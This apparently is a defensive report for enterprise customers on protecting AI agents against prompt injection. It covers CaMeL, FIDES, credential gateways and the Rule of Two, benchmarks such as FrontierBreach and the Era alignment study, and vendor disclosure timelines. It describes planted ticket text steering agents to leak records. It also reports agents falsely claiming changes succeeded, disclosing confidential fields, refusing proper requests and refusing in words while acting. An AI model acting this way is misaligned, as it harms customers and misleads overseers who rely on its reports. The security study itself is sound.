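CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is designed to close this gap. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026), the planner writes its plan as a short program. Separate software runs the program and attaches to every value a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks these records and allows or denies the call. A policy could, for example, block email to an address that came from a stranger's message.

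If the policies are right, planted text cannot add a step to the plan or send a value anywhere the policies forbid. It can still distort a value that the policies allow, such as the wording of a summary. The design also treats the employee's request as trusted, so if an employee pastes a supplier's email into the request, any text planted in the email reaches the planner.

CaMeL checks each call only when it is about to happen, so a plan can fail at its last step after the agent has done all the other work. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. One of their rules, slightly simplified, is:

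AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every possible path", and a tainted value is one derived from untrusted text. The rule therefore rejects any plan that could make a payment whose recipient or amount came from untrusted text. The planner receives a description of the path that broke the rule and can try again.

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary widely. Many come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance there as comparable to an undefended agent's. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the reduction for designs of this kind at up to 30%.

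The results are much worse on open-ended work. *AgentDyn* (2026) used 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan as it learns more, and reports a severe drop in CaMeL's performance. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any model. No attack succeeded either, but that has little value if the agent can't complete the tasks. CaMeL also needs extensive policies for each new set of tasks, which may partly explain the result.

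### Labelling data by origin and secrecy

Labels can also address the weakness in the MATRA example, where a permitted recipient could receive another customer's data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft prototype that labels the data an agent handles. One label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and another lists who may read it.

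When the agent combines data, FIDES combines the labels cautiously. Anything that derives partly from untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. Suppose supplier A and the help desk may read one ticket, while supplier B and the help desk may read another. The permitted readers of a text based on both are:

{A, help desk} ∩ {B, help desk} = {help desk}

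FIDES can enforce two rules before a tool call. An action with consequences may go ahead only if untrusted data did not influence it. Data may be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Emailing the combined text to supplier A would break the second rule, even if A is on the company's list of permitted addresses.

If the rule on actions were applied strictly, a help-desk agent could do little after reading a single stranger's ticket, because every later decision would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text in variables, as CaMeL does, and can let the planner see very short answers from a reader model. A yes or no carries one bit of information, and a choice from eight categories carries three (2³ = 8). An administrator can decide that such an answer may influence an action. Planted text could still cause a wrong answer, but an answer this short cannot carry an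 instruction to search for passwords.

The formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, is that secret data cannot flow directly to someone not entitled to it. Information can still leak through the agent's choices. If the agent replied to supplier A only when supplier B's contract had expired, A could learn about the contract by receiving a reply. Costa and colleagues argue that blocking such leaks would restrict the agent too much.

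The guarantee also requires correct labels, including on copies and summaries. Even correct labels would not have protected the paid bookings in MATRA, because the request came from the developer, whom the system trusts.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Against a simple agent with no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. Hiding text in variables reduced this to 21, and also enforcing the rules reduced it to zero. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed without an attack.

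| Type of task | Simple agent, no rules | Simple agent with the rules | FIDES with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack messaging | 93% | 20% | 48% |

FIDES completed many of the tasks that the rules stopped a simple agent from completing, except in travel, where the rules rarely blocked tasks and GPT-4o had difficulty using the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. The tested version did not use the restricted short answers, which might have helped with some of the remaining tasks.

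### A gateway that holds the credentials

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential alone does not establish which actions are authorised. A policy gateway keeps the credentials in software separate from the agent, so the agent has to request each action.

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes such a gateway. The agent proposes an action, and trusted software checks it against the company's policy. If the proposal passes, the software issues a signed permission for that exact action on that exact record. The gateway then confirms that the agent's request matches the permission, marks the permission as used, obtains the credential and sends the request.

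A permission to resolve one ticket does not let an agent resolve another, and two copies of an agent cannot both use it. If the connection fails and nobody knows whether the action took effect, the permission still counts as used, so the agent cannot simply repeat the action.

These guarantees hold even if an attacker controls the agent completely. They require that nobody has compromised the policy or the software that issues permissions, and that every route to the records goes through the gateway. An old integration with its own password, for example, would bypass the gateway.

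He and Yu tested a prototype on one computer, with a scripted agent and a stand-in for the business system. When 32 requests arrived at once with the same permission, only one took effect. The gateway also rejected altered requests. But when they deliberately set a permissive policy, a harmful action passed every check. They did not measure how many ordinary tasks an agent can complete behind the gateway.

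*From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a related design, in which staff sign the permitted steps in advance. On 30 simulated office tasks, the agent fully completed five without the gateway and four with it, while successful attacks fell from six to none. A difference of one task is too small to show whether the gateway reduces task completion, and the agent failed to fully complete most tasks even without it.

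The same researchers also tested attacks that changed only details such as the payee or the amount, not the agent's choice of tool. These succeeded in 52% of cases against DeepSeek's chat model without the gateway, and in none with it. A gateway that checked only the tool's name would have missed them. However, the design requires staff to know the steps in advance, so the researchers exclude open-ended agents from its scope.

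Some harness defences leave part of the decision to another model. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined fixed rules with a model that judges suspicious actions, and reduced attack success by about 42% on average. This extra layer is worthwhile, but it does not offer the kind of guarantee that the gateway is designed to provide.

### The supplier's ticket under the separated design

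Suppose the fictional company rebuilds its assistant with a separate planner and reader. A help-desk employee opens the malicious ticket and asks for a draft reply.

1. The planner receives the employee's request and the ticket number, but not the supplier's words. It writes the whole plan.
2. The platform puts the ticket's text in a variable.
3. The reader chooses one of seven fault categories or "other".
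4. The platform finds the approved help article for that category.
5. The reader drafts a reply from the ticket and the article.
6. The employee checks the draft, and the platform sends it to the address that filed the ticket.

The planted text, which asks for passwords from old tickets, reaches the reader in steps 3 and 5. Even if it deceives the reader both times, the reader cannot search for anything and has only one ticket and one help article, neither of which contains a colleague's password. The attacker can still cause a wrong category or a misleading draft, perhaps one that urges the employee to call a false support number. In the original design, a model deceived by the same text could have accessed 200,000 tickets.

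Like other narrow permissions, this one makes the assistant less convenient for the company, because it can no longer consult old tickets. Labels could restore that feature for employees by letting the platform show them a draft based on several suppliers' tickets but refuse to email it to any of those suppliers.

The assistant also handles unexpected requests badly. If the supplier mentions a wrong invoice as well as the portal, that detail never reaches the planner, so the plan has no step for correcting the invoice. The reader can choose "other", which sends the ticket to an employee. If a fifth of the 10,000 tickets that outsiders file each year are marked "other", staff will handle 2,000 themselves, or about eight per working day.

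### Does separation remove what people pay for?

Companies buy agents partly to avoid planning for every case, and strict separation brings back much of that planning. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed involved following instructions in a file, which its rules are meant to prevent. A help desk has the same problem, because staff often should carry out the requests in strangers' tickets. *AgentDyn* included helpful instructions in outside text for this reason. Some input filters did about as badly as CaMeL on it, because they could not distinguish those instructions from malicious ones.

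One reply is that a company rarely needs an agent that can do every kind of task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an email assistant's choice and order of actions should seldom depend on what strangers write, so limiting it to a fixed plan loses little usefulness. This argument is convincing for summaries and common faults, but less so for a ticket about a problem nobody has seen before.

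Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it counts every task an undefended agent completes, although in practice many such agents need a person's approval before each consequential action. They instead counted the AgentDojo tasks that agents completed without any approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24%, FIDES 50%, and a new version whose planner is given the rules 59%.

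The new version can also ask a person to endorse a piece of text. If a colleague emails a list of ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But a single careless endorsement would let planted text direct every later action.

The argument is strong for a company that would otherwise require approval for every action. A company that already lets its agent email suppliers unsupervised has no approvals to save, so it would notice only the tasks the agent no longer completes. But such a company is also the most exposed to planted text, so it has the most to gain in safety.

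Better models should complete more tasks under the separated design, as o1 did in the travel tasks, but they cannot complete a task that the rules forbid. For a help desk, the sensible compromise is probably to use the separated design for common requests and leave unusual ones to the staff who already handle them.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Most customers cannot rebuild a vendor's agent, but they can usually choose what it reads and which tools it has. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler rule that they can apply through those settings. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

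- **A:** It processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change things or communicate with the outside.

The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but property C includes making changes, so it also covers vandalism. According to Meta, an agent that needs all three should not run without supervision. The fictional company could configure its assistant in any of these ways:

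| Properties | What the assistant does | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Reads suppliers' tickets and searches old ones, while employees make all changes and send all emails | Automatic replies and updates |
| A and C | Answers suppliers from public help articles, without access to private records | Answers that depend on a supplier's history |
| B and C | Updates records and sends emails, but reads only text that staff wrote themselves | Any work on suppliers' tickets |

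The first row probably suits a help desk best, since the assistant can still save staff a lot of reading.

The rule is easy to break by accident. A new session starts with none of the previous conversation, but the assistant may have saved a summary of a supplier's email in the work notes. If an assistant with properties B and C then reads those notes, it has all three. Two agents that each satisfy the rule can also break it together if one can call the other.

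Meta warns that a design can follow the rule and still fail, for example when a user confirms an action without checking it. The rule also puts access to one private ticket and access to 205,000 records in the same category, property B, so a customer still needs to keep permissions narrow.

### What the platforms document

According to their documentation, the major platforms have parts of a policy gateway. Workday checks both the employee's and the agent's permissions, ServiceNow provides role masking and supervised execution, Salesforce has a Trusted URLs list, and Microsoft filters what its sales agent receives.

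These controls still apply when planted text deceives the model, but unlike FIDES, they do not check whether a stranger's words led the model to request the action.

Atlassian's supervised mode partly resembles the separated design, because an employee approves a plan for the whole request. However, the model presumably writes that plan after reading the request, so planted text could influence the plan.

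Customers should treat separate readers and origin labels as research until a vendor documents them for the product they are buying. Microsoft researchers built FIDES, but they tested a prototype on simulated tasks, so their work is not evidence that Copilot works the same way. KedgeFlow is also a prototype. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes CaMeL as well suited to companies that cannot retrain their models, but notes that plans written in Python, a general-purpose programming language, are hard to analyse in advance.

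A customer can ask the vendor whether the model that reads outsiders' text also chooses which tools to call, and whether the platform tracks the source of the text behind each tool call. If one model does both and the platform does not track sources, the customer will have to apply the Rule of Two through the product's settings.

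## Testing the model and the platform together

A vendor's answers describe how a platform should work, but a customer also needs to know how often attacks succeed in practice and how often the assistant does harm with no attacker involved. Researchers published several large tests of both in 2026. The results also bear on the harder question of how much of the risk lies in the model and how much in the software around it.

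### How much models differ under attack

In November 2026 PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* compared 22 models working as agents on office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor took the tasks from GDPval, an existing collection of workplace tasks, and added attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in the real world. The attackers' aims included stealing data and holding files to ransom. These are some of the results:

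| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance, but the order near the top is less certain. The published rates are all consistent with 210 runs per model, and if that is the total, 2.4% represents only five successful attacks.

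A newer model is not always safer. Grok improved from 91.4% to 33.3% between versions 4.5 and 4.7, but Kimi got worse between K3 and K3.1 Pro. A vendor's model upgrade could therefore make a customer's assistant less safe even if the customer changes no settings.

PromptArmor sells security services and advertises that its attacks succeed more often against leading models than any other benchmark's. It therefore has a reason to choose strong attacks, and its success rates may be higher than an ordinary attacker would achieve. This bias matters less when comparing models.

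Model vendors report lower failure rates in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with their models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's August 2026 update put GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate at 3.77% for instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Two related models, Terra and Luna, had rates of 3.32% and 2.94%. Sol failed only about 0.05% of the time when the user attacked it directly. The rate for hidden instructions is the relevant one for an assistant that reads strangers' tickets.

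Sol's rate in FrontierBreach is almost nine times its rate in OpenAI's indirect tests. Both rates can be correct, because the attacks, tasks and tools were different. A customer therefore can't apply a percentage from a system card to a help desk.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. That is good evidence of progress, but many attacks can still succeed against a model with a record score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that, in its own alignment tests, "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

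### Harm without a successful attacker

Attack benchmarks don't measure the harm an assistant does while carrying out an honest request. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, October 2026) measured this harm on ten simulated business systems, including Salesforce, Zendesk, Jira and Slack. The product Era generates a fictional company, with its staff, customers and records, and imitates the programming interfaces of real business software. The researchers gave 19 models 41 ordinary requests, three times each.

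A gateway sat between the agent and the simulated systems. It let the agent read anything. In most tasks it refused every change, reported that nothing had changed and recorded the attempt. In a few tasks it reported success but still changed nothing. Unlike the policy gateways described above, this one was there to measure behaviour. If an agent tried to send a customer a confidential figure, the researchers counted it as a disclosure even though the message was never sent.

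The agents gave an answer in 2,304 runs, and the researchers found at least one violation in 918 of them, or 40%. They sorted those 918 runs into six classes:

| Violation | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | 290 | Telling a clinic that a patient's record is up to date after the system refused the update |
| Following planted text | 266 | Reporting a solved ticket as open because planted Slack messages said so |
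| Sensitive data sent to the wrong audience | 249 | Telling a customer the company's confidential estimate of whether it will renew |
| Unsupported promise | 93 | Promising a credit that no record supports |
| Action against policy | 13 | Trying to delete records that the company must keep |
| Refusing a proper request | 7 | Declining to report a credit that staff had approved |

Following planted text accounts for 266 of the 918. The other 652 fall into classes that need no attacker, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not prevent them.

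Narrowing a model's permissions, as advised earlier, gives it more chances to make false claims, because the platform refuses more changes and the model has to report each refusal correctly. In the task about a patient's allergy, models falsely told the clinic that the record was up to date in 10 of 57 runs. The benchmark probably overstates how often this happens, because its gateway refused far more changes than a normal platform would. The platform can show employees directly whether a change went through, so that they don't have to rely on the model's account.

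Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Amazon's Nova Pro and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest violation rates, at 22% to 24% of their answered runs. But Nova Pro did its task correctly in only 30 of 122 answered runs. In another 64, it committed no violation but also failed to do the task, for example because it declined it or gave a wrong answer. GPT-6 Astra, with almost the same violation rate, was correct in 88 of 123.

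The researchers paired several tasks with a "safe twin", which looks the same but makes a legitimate request, to catch models that stay safe by refusing everything. In one task, a customer falsely claims that the company has approved a 20% credit, and in its twin, the staff really have approved one. A good assistant has to check the record and answer the two requests differently.

Doing well on one kind of task did not mean a model would do well on another. GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 18 runs on refunds and orders, but 12 in 36 runs on confidential fields and planted documents. Claude Opus 5.5 had 12 violations in the refund and order runs and only 3 in the others. Only two of the 41 tasks concerned personnel records, so the benchmark is weak evidence about which model to trust in an HR platform.

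The totals also depend on judgement. The researchers decided how to grade some borderline cases after seeing early results, and their decisions raised Opus 5.5's rate from 17% to 22%. A person read every run that the grading software flagged, but not the runs it passed, so some violations may have gone unnoticed. The totals may also be higher than they would be at a real company, because most tasks gave the model no rules about who may see what, and a company would normally supply some.

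### The same model in a different harness

Sadon and colleagues used one harness for every model, so their results cannot show what a different harness would change. Other researchers have run the same model in several harnesses, mostly general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw or coding agents such as Claude Code. None was a ticketing or HR product, so the results apply only loosely to such products.

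*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest change. It tested 14 combinations of six models and three harnesses on 128 cases, running each case three times. Each case combined an ordinary task with an instruction planted in something the agent handles, such as a message, a configuration file or an add-on. Attacks on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 succeeded 54.7% of the time in OpenClaw, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot. The model completed 93% to 97% of its ordinary tasks in all three, so the safer harnesses were not simply stopping it from working.

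The researchers suspect that the harnesses differ in how they tell the model where text came from and what it is allowed to do, but they did not test that explanation separately. Another model graded the runs, and its judgments of attack success agreed with fixed automatic checks in about 90% of a sample. That agreement is high enough to detect a fourfold difference, but not a gap of a few percentage points.

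Noticing an attack was not enough to stop it. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 pointed out a concrete risk in 92.2% of runs, yet attacks succeeded in 54.7%, so in at least 46.9% of runs the model identified a risk and the attack still succeeded. Similarly, in the ShareLeak case, Microsoft's safeguards flagged a risk but did not stop the attack.

Changing the harness can also make a model less safe. In *LITMUS*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) moved six models from OpenClaw to Hermes and gave them the same 117 harmful requests, with a few adapted to the new software. The share that GPT-5.3-Codex carried out fell from 58.1% in OpenClaw to 34.5% in Hermes, while Qwen3.6-plus's share rose from 55.8% to 76.1%. These were direct requests to do harm, so the experiment measures how often a model refuses such requests more than how easily planted text can misdirect it. Still, the results show that which of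 these harnesses is safer depends on the model running in it.

In June 2026 Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, reported on 15 configurations, pairing five models with three versions of the same kind of agent platform. One version, SeClaw, has extra security controls. The researchers ran 406 attacks on each configuration. Four of the results show why the question of how much risk lies in the model has no single answer:

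| | OpenClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.9% |

Switching from GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw to Opus 4.6 on SeClaw lowers the attack success rate by 48.8 percentage points. Changing either the model or the platform alone lowers it by 47.8 points, and then changing the other lowers it by only 1.0 more. How much of the improvement is credited to each therefore depends on which is changed first.

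The overall rate for Opus 4.6 also combines large changes in opposite directions. On SeClaw, the success rate of attacks through malicious add-ons fell from 54% to 18%, but that of attacks through the agent's stored memory and settings rose from 10% to 32%. A company that allows no add-ons would therefore have been less safe on SeClaw. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate of attacks through instructions in documents rose from 58% to 71%. The researchers attribute the model's setbacks partly to SeClaw's more structured tools. The model had left passwords out of free text, but it included them when a tool had a required message field.

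The model made no difference to one class of attack, malicious plug-ins, because their code ran inside the platform without passing through the model. These attacks succeeded every time on the two platforms without SeClaw's controls and never on SeClaw. SeClaw stopped them by refusing to load any plug-in that runs this way, so users also lose the useful ones.

*HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines delayed attacks, in which text planted in an agent's memory or files takes effect during a later, harmless task. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the attack success rate was 4.0% in OpenAI's own coding harness, Codex, and 16.9% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Within Claude Code, the rate ranged from 1.3% to 54.3% across six models. The researchers conclude that a safety claim is meaningful only for a particular pairing of model and harness.

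By contrast, *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) reported that the model mattered more than the harness for coding agents. Changing the model moved attack success by 22 to 31 points, and changing the harness moved it by at most 9. The results in *LITMUS* partly agree. Its six models differed by 31 points within OpenClaw and 42 within Hermes, while moving a model between the two changed its rate by an average of 12 points.

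The choice of model therefore probably affects whether an attack succeeds more than the choice among harnesses like these does. But the harnesses are fairly similar. They all give the model broad access to tools, and none keeps outsiders' text away from the planner. Microsoft's FIDES prototype does keep that text away, and it stopped every attack in its tests when its rules were switched on. Comparing an ordinary harness with that kind of design would presumably show a much larger effect from the harness. These studies also count an attack as a success whether it exposes one record or a whole database, which leaves out most of what a business platform controls.

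### A hundred attempts on the best model

Suppose the fictional company chooses a model with a rate of 2.4%, the lowest in FrontierBreach, and an attacker files 100 malicious tickets. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.024)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.91

or about 91%. The benchmark's margin of error makes a large difference here. A true rate of 0.2% would give 18%, and a true rate of 4.6% would give 99%.

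Like the fifty tickets in the earlier example, real attempts are not independent. An average of 2.4% could mean that every malicious ticket has a 2.4% chance of working. It could also mean that 2.4% of wordings always work and the rest never do. In that case, sending the same ticket 100 times would still give the attacker a 2.4% chance. An attacker who writes 100 different tickets gets closer to 91%, and one who learns from each failure could do better.

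Sadon and colleagues found that leaks clustered in particular models. In one task, 12 of the 19 models told a customer a confidential score at least once in three runs, and seven did so every time. If each run had a 50% chance of a leak, only two or three models would have leaked the score in all three.

Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, against repeated attacks. According to figures reproduced by SuperAlign, attacks on an agent that operated a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 78.6% after eight. Repetition therefore helped the attackers much less than the formula predicts, but it still more than quadrupled their success rate. Safeguards reduced the figure for 200 attempts to 57.1%, and VentureBeat also reports that persistent attackers succeeded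 more than half the time. In a coding environment with restricted tools, the same model withstood all 200 attempts, but the tasks were different, so the comparison does not isolate the host's effect.

The host also determines how many records a successful attack can expose. The next table shows the chance of at least one success multiplied by the number of records the assistant can reach under three of the permission designs described earlier. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that a successful attacker gets every record within reach, so the results are upper estimates of the average loss.

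| Records within reach | 2.4% model, 1 attempt | 91.4% model, 1 attempt | 2.4% model, 100 attempts | 91.4% model, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205,000 (broad service account) | 4,920 | 187,000 | 187,000 | 205,000 |
| 2,000 (unresolved tickets only) | 48 | 1,828 | 1,824 | 2,000 |
| 1 (the malicious ticket only) | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

A hundred attempts on the best model gain an attacker about as much as one attempt on the worst. The better model is extremely useful against an attacker who sends a single email, but against one who keeps trying, it reduces the average loss by only about 9%. Limiting the assistant to unresolved tickets reduces that loss by 99%, whichever model it uses.

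The company can also cut a series of attempts short. Suppose it notices one in twenty failed attacks and immediately stops the assistant from reading outsiders' tickets until someone has investigated. If each attempt has a 2.4% chance of success, the attacker would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding before the company notices, however many tickets they planned to send. Blocking only the sender's address would achieve much less, since the attacker can get a new one for free.

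### What to test before launch

Some tests do not need the model. A tester can check whether the assistant can open a personnel file by logging in to its account and trying. A tester can also replace the model with a simple script that requests every forbidden action, such as emailing an unlisted address or changing an account's roles. If the platform blocks a request, it will block the same request from any model until someone changes the settings. If the platform allows even one forbidden action, that is enough reason to delay the launch.

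Testing can only estimate how often a model fails, even when it passes every test. If an assistant passes all of n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Suppose the fictional company copies the Era benchmark's design and runs 41 tasks three times each. If all 123 runs are clean, the company can rule out only failure rates above about 2.4%, the rate that gave a persistent attacker a 91% chance of success. Repeated runs of the same task tend to give similar results, so 123 different tasks would be better evidence.

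The number of clean runs a company needs depends on what the assistant can reach. Suppose the company will accept an average loss of one record per malicious ticket. An assistant that can reach 2,000 records would need a failure rate below 1 in 2,000, which takes about 6,000 clean runs to establish. An assistant that can reach 200,000 records would need about 600,000 runs. An assistant limited to the malicious ticket meets the standard even if every attack succeeds. Beyond a certain point, narrowing the assistant's permissions takes less work than testing it.

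The company should run these tests on a copy of its platform, with the real settings, invented records and no outgoing connections to the real world. Niu and colleagues put a unique marker in each planted credential and searched nine output channels for it, including replies, outgoing messages, stored memory and logs. The same method would suit a help desk. If a marker from one supplier's ticket appears in a draft to another supplier, testers know there is a leak without having to judge what the assistant meant.

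Testers should also check the records themselves, because the assistant's answer may not match what happened. In the Era benchmark, assistants reported changes that had not happened. *LITMUS* found the reverse in 3% to 5% of cases on OpenClaw, where the agent refused a harmful request in words even though the operation had gone through.

For the fictional company, a first set of tests might look like this:

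| Test | Result needed before launch | Repeat after |
|---|---|---|
| Request a personnel file from the assistant's account | The platform refuses | Any change to roles or to the agent's identity |
| Have a script request each forbidden action | The platform refuses every one | Any new tool, agent or connection |
| Summarise tickets with planted text, in many wordings | No marker reaches anyone not entitled to it | Any change of model, prompt or tool |
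| Answer a customer whose record includes confidential fields | The reply leaves those fields out without denying that they exist | Any change of model or prompt, or any new field |
| Attempt a change that the platform will refuse | The assistant reports the failure | Any change of model or prompt |
| Handle ordinary tickets, including safe twins | Enough correct answers to justify using the assistant | Any change of model, prompt or permissions |

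The last row is there because of Nova Pro. Without that row, the company could approve an assistant that passes every safety test by doing very little.

### After each model change

The company should rerun all the model tests when it adopts a new model, even if the vendor describes that model as safer. It should keep the old test cases to compare results, and add new ones based on recently disclosed attacks. The vendor may have trained the new model to resist the old attacks, which would make a perfect score on them less informative.

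Small differences between versions are usually due to chance. If the old model failed 3 of 123 runs and the new one fails 6, chance could easily explain the increase, and the company should run more cases before deciding. A rise from 3 to 15 is a real warning. The extra runs need not be expensive, since using a model for all 123 runs of the Era benchmark cost between $4 and $162. Reading the failures takes longer, but a person has to do it to see whether the assistant sent a supplier someone else's prices or just phrased a refusal badly.

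Changes to the platform also need testing, since GLM-5.2 became four times easier to attack in a different harness. When the prompt or tools change, the company should repeat the model tests on its current model. If the results get worse, it can return to the earlier platform version where the vendor allows that. Otherwise, it can remove the tools that let the assistant change records or send email, and limit it to writing summaries until the tests pass again.

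## Responding when a vulnerability is disclosed

An assistant can pass every test before launch and still have a flaw that an outside researcher finds months later. The platform vendor has often fixed the flaw by the time customers hear about it, but customers still have to find out whether anyone exploited it before the fix and whether their own agents have the same weakness.

### How a flaw becomes public

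A researcher who finds a flaw in a cloud platform normally tells the vendor in private. The vendor fixes it, publishes an advisory and lists the flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. The researcher publishes an explanation of the attack only afterwards, because publishing before the fix would teach attackers a method that still worked. Aim Security held back its account of EchoLeak until Microsoft had fixed the flaw (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

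Customers do not see the private report, and on a hosted platform they rarely notice the fix, because the vendor makes it on its own servers. GCVE's entry for EchoLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), is tagged "exclusively-hosted-service", meaning that customers have no copy of the software to update.

ServiceNow cannot install updates on servers that its customers run, so those customers had to apply the BodySnatcher update themselves. Some hosted customers may also have needed to act, although AppOmni told them that they did not. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the October update went to the majority of hosted installations. In the flaw's catalogue entry, GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026), ServiceNow lists "hosted customers with unique configurations" among those it had supplied with updates. A hosted customer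 with an unusual setup should check that it has the fixed version.

Advisories can be very short. On 4 June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) described SearchLeak in one sentence, as a command injection that let an outsider disclose information over a network. Microsoft added that it had already fixed the flaw, that customers did not need to act, and that nobody had exploited it. Customers could not tell from the advisory that the weakness was in Copilot's search page, that the attack began with a link, or how long the flaw had existed. The title did not identify the flaw either, since Microsoft had used the same one for EchoLeak a year earlier. Varonis published the useful details in an article 11 days later.

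A researcher's article usually has the most detail, but it describes a demonstration, so customers can't learn from it whether anyone attacked them. It also gives attackers the method. This does little harm if the vendor runs the only copy of the software and has already fixed it, but it increases the danger to customers who host their own copy and have not upgraded.

Vendors sometimes release protective changes without naming a flaw. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* page announced that Agentforce would require a person's confirmation before an agent updated certain customer contact details, to reduce the risk from prompt injection. Some weeks before Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, Salesforce also announced that it would enforce its Trusted URLs list. A security team that watches only the CVE catalogue would have missed both announcements.

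### How long the fixes took

The first interval in this table runs from the researcher's report to the fix, and the second runs from the fix to the catalogue entry or the researcher's article, whichever came first. If only the month of an event is public, the interval is a range.

| Flaw | Reported to the vendor | Fixed | Entry or article | Report to fix | Fix to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
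| BodySnatcher | 23 October 2025 | 30 October 2025 | 12 January 2026 | 7 days | 74 days |
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | 90 to 150 days | 11 to 41 days |
| ForcedLeak | 28 July 2025 | 8 September 2025 | 25 September 2025 | 42 days | 17 days |
| SalesBleed | June 2026 | 18 August 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 49 to 78 days | 37 days |
| SearchLeak | Not public | By 4 June 2026 | 4 June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

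AppOmni published its own timeline for BodySnatcher. The months for EchoLeak come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the dates for ForcedLeak come from the security company Nudge Security, and those for SalesBleed come from Poireault. For SearchLeak, OpenCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) shows that Microsoft reserved the catalogue number on 30 April. But vendors can reserve numbers in advance, so this does not establish when Varonis made its report.

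ServiceNow could stop the demonstrated attack by replacing a secret and removing one agent, so its seven-day response does not show that it is more careful than Microsoft. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that Microsoft needed time to involve the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Gruss said the process took five months in total, which he considered very slow.

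A later and simpler flaw took about as long to patch, so novelty can't be the whole explanation. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Varonis told Microsoft in August 2025 about Reprompt, a one-click attack on the consumer version of Copilot. Microsoft patched it in January 2026.

During the first interval, customers are exposed and usually don't know it. During the second, hosted customers are safe from the demonstrated attack, but some evidence of any earlier attack may disappear. ServiceNow avoided much of that problem by emailing customers on the day of the fix. The public didn't find out until January, when the catalogue entry and AppOmni's article appeared. *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* (Willing, 2026) covered the article two days after the entry was published.

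### What a severity score leaves out

CVSS scores a vulnerability from 0 to 10 based on the answers to a fixed set of questions, such as whether the attacker needs a login, whether the victim has to do anything and how much confidential data could leak.

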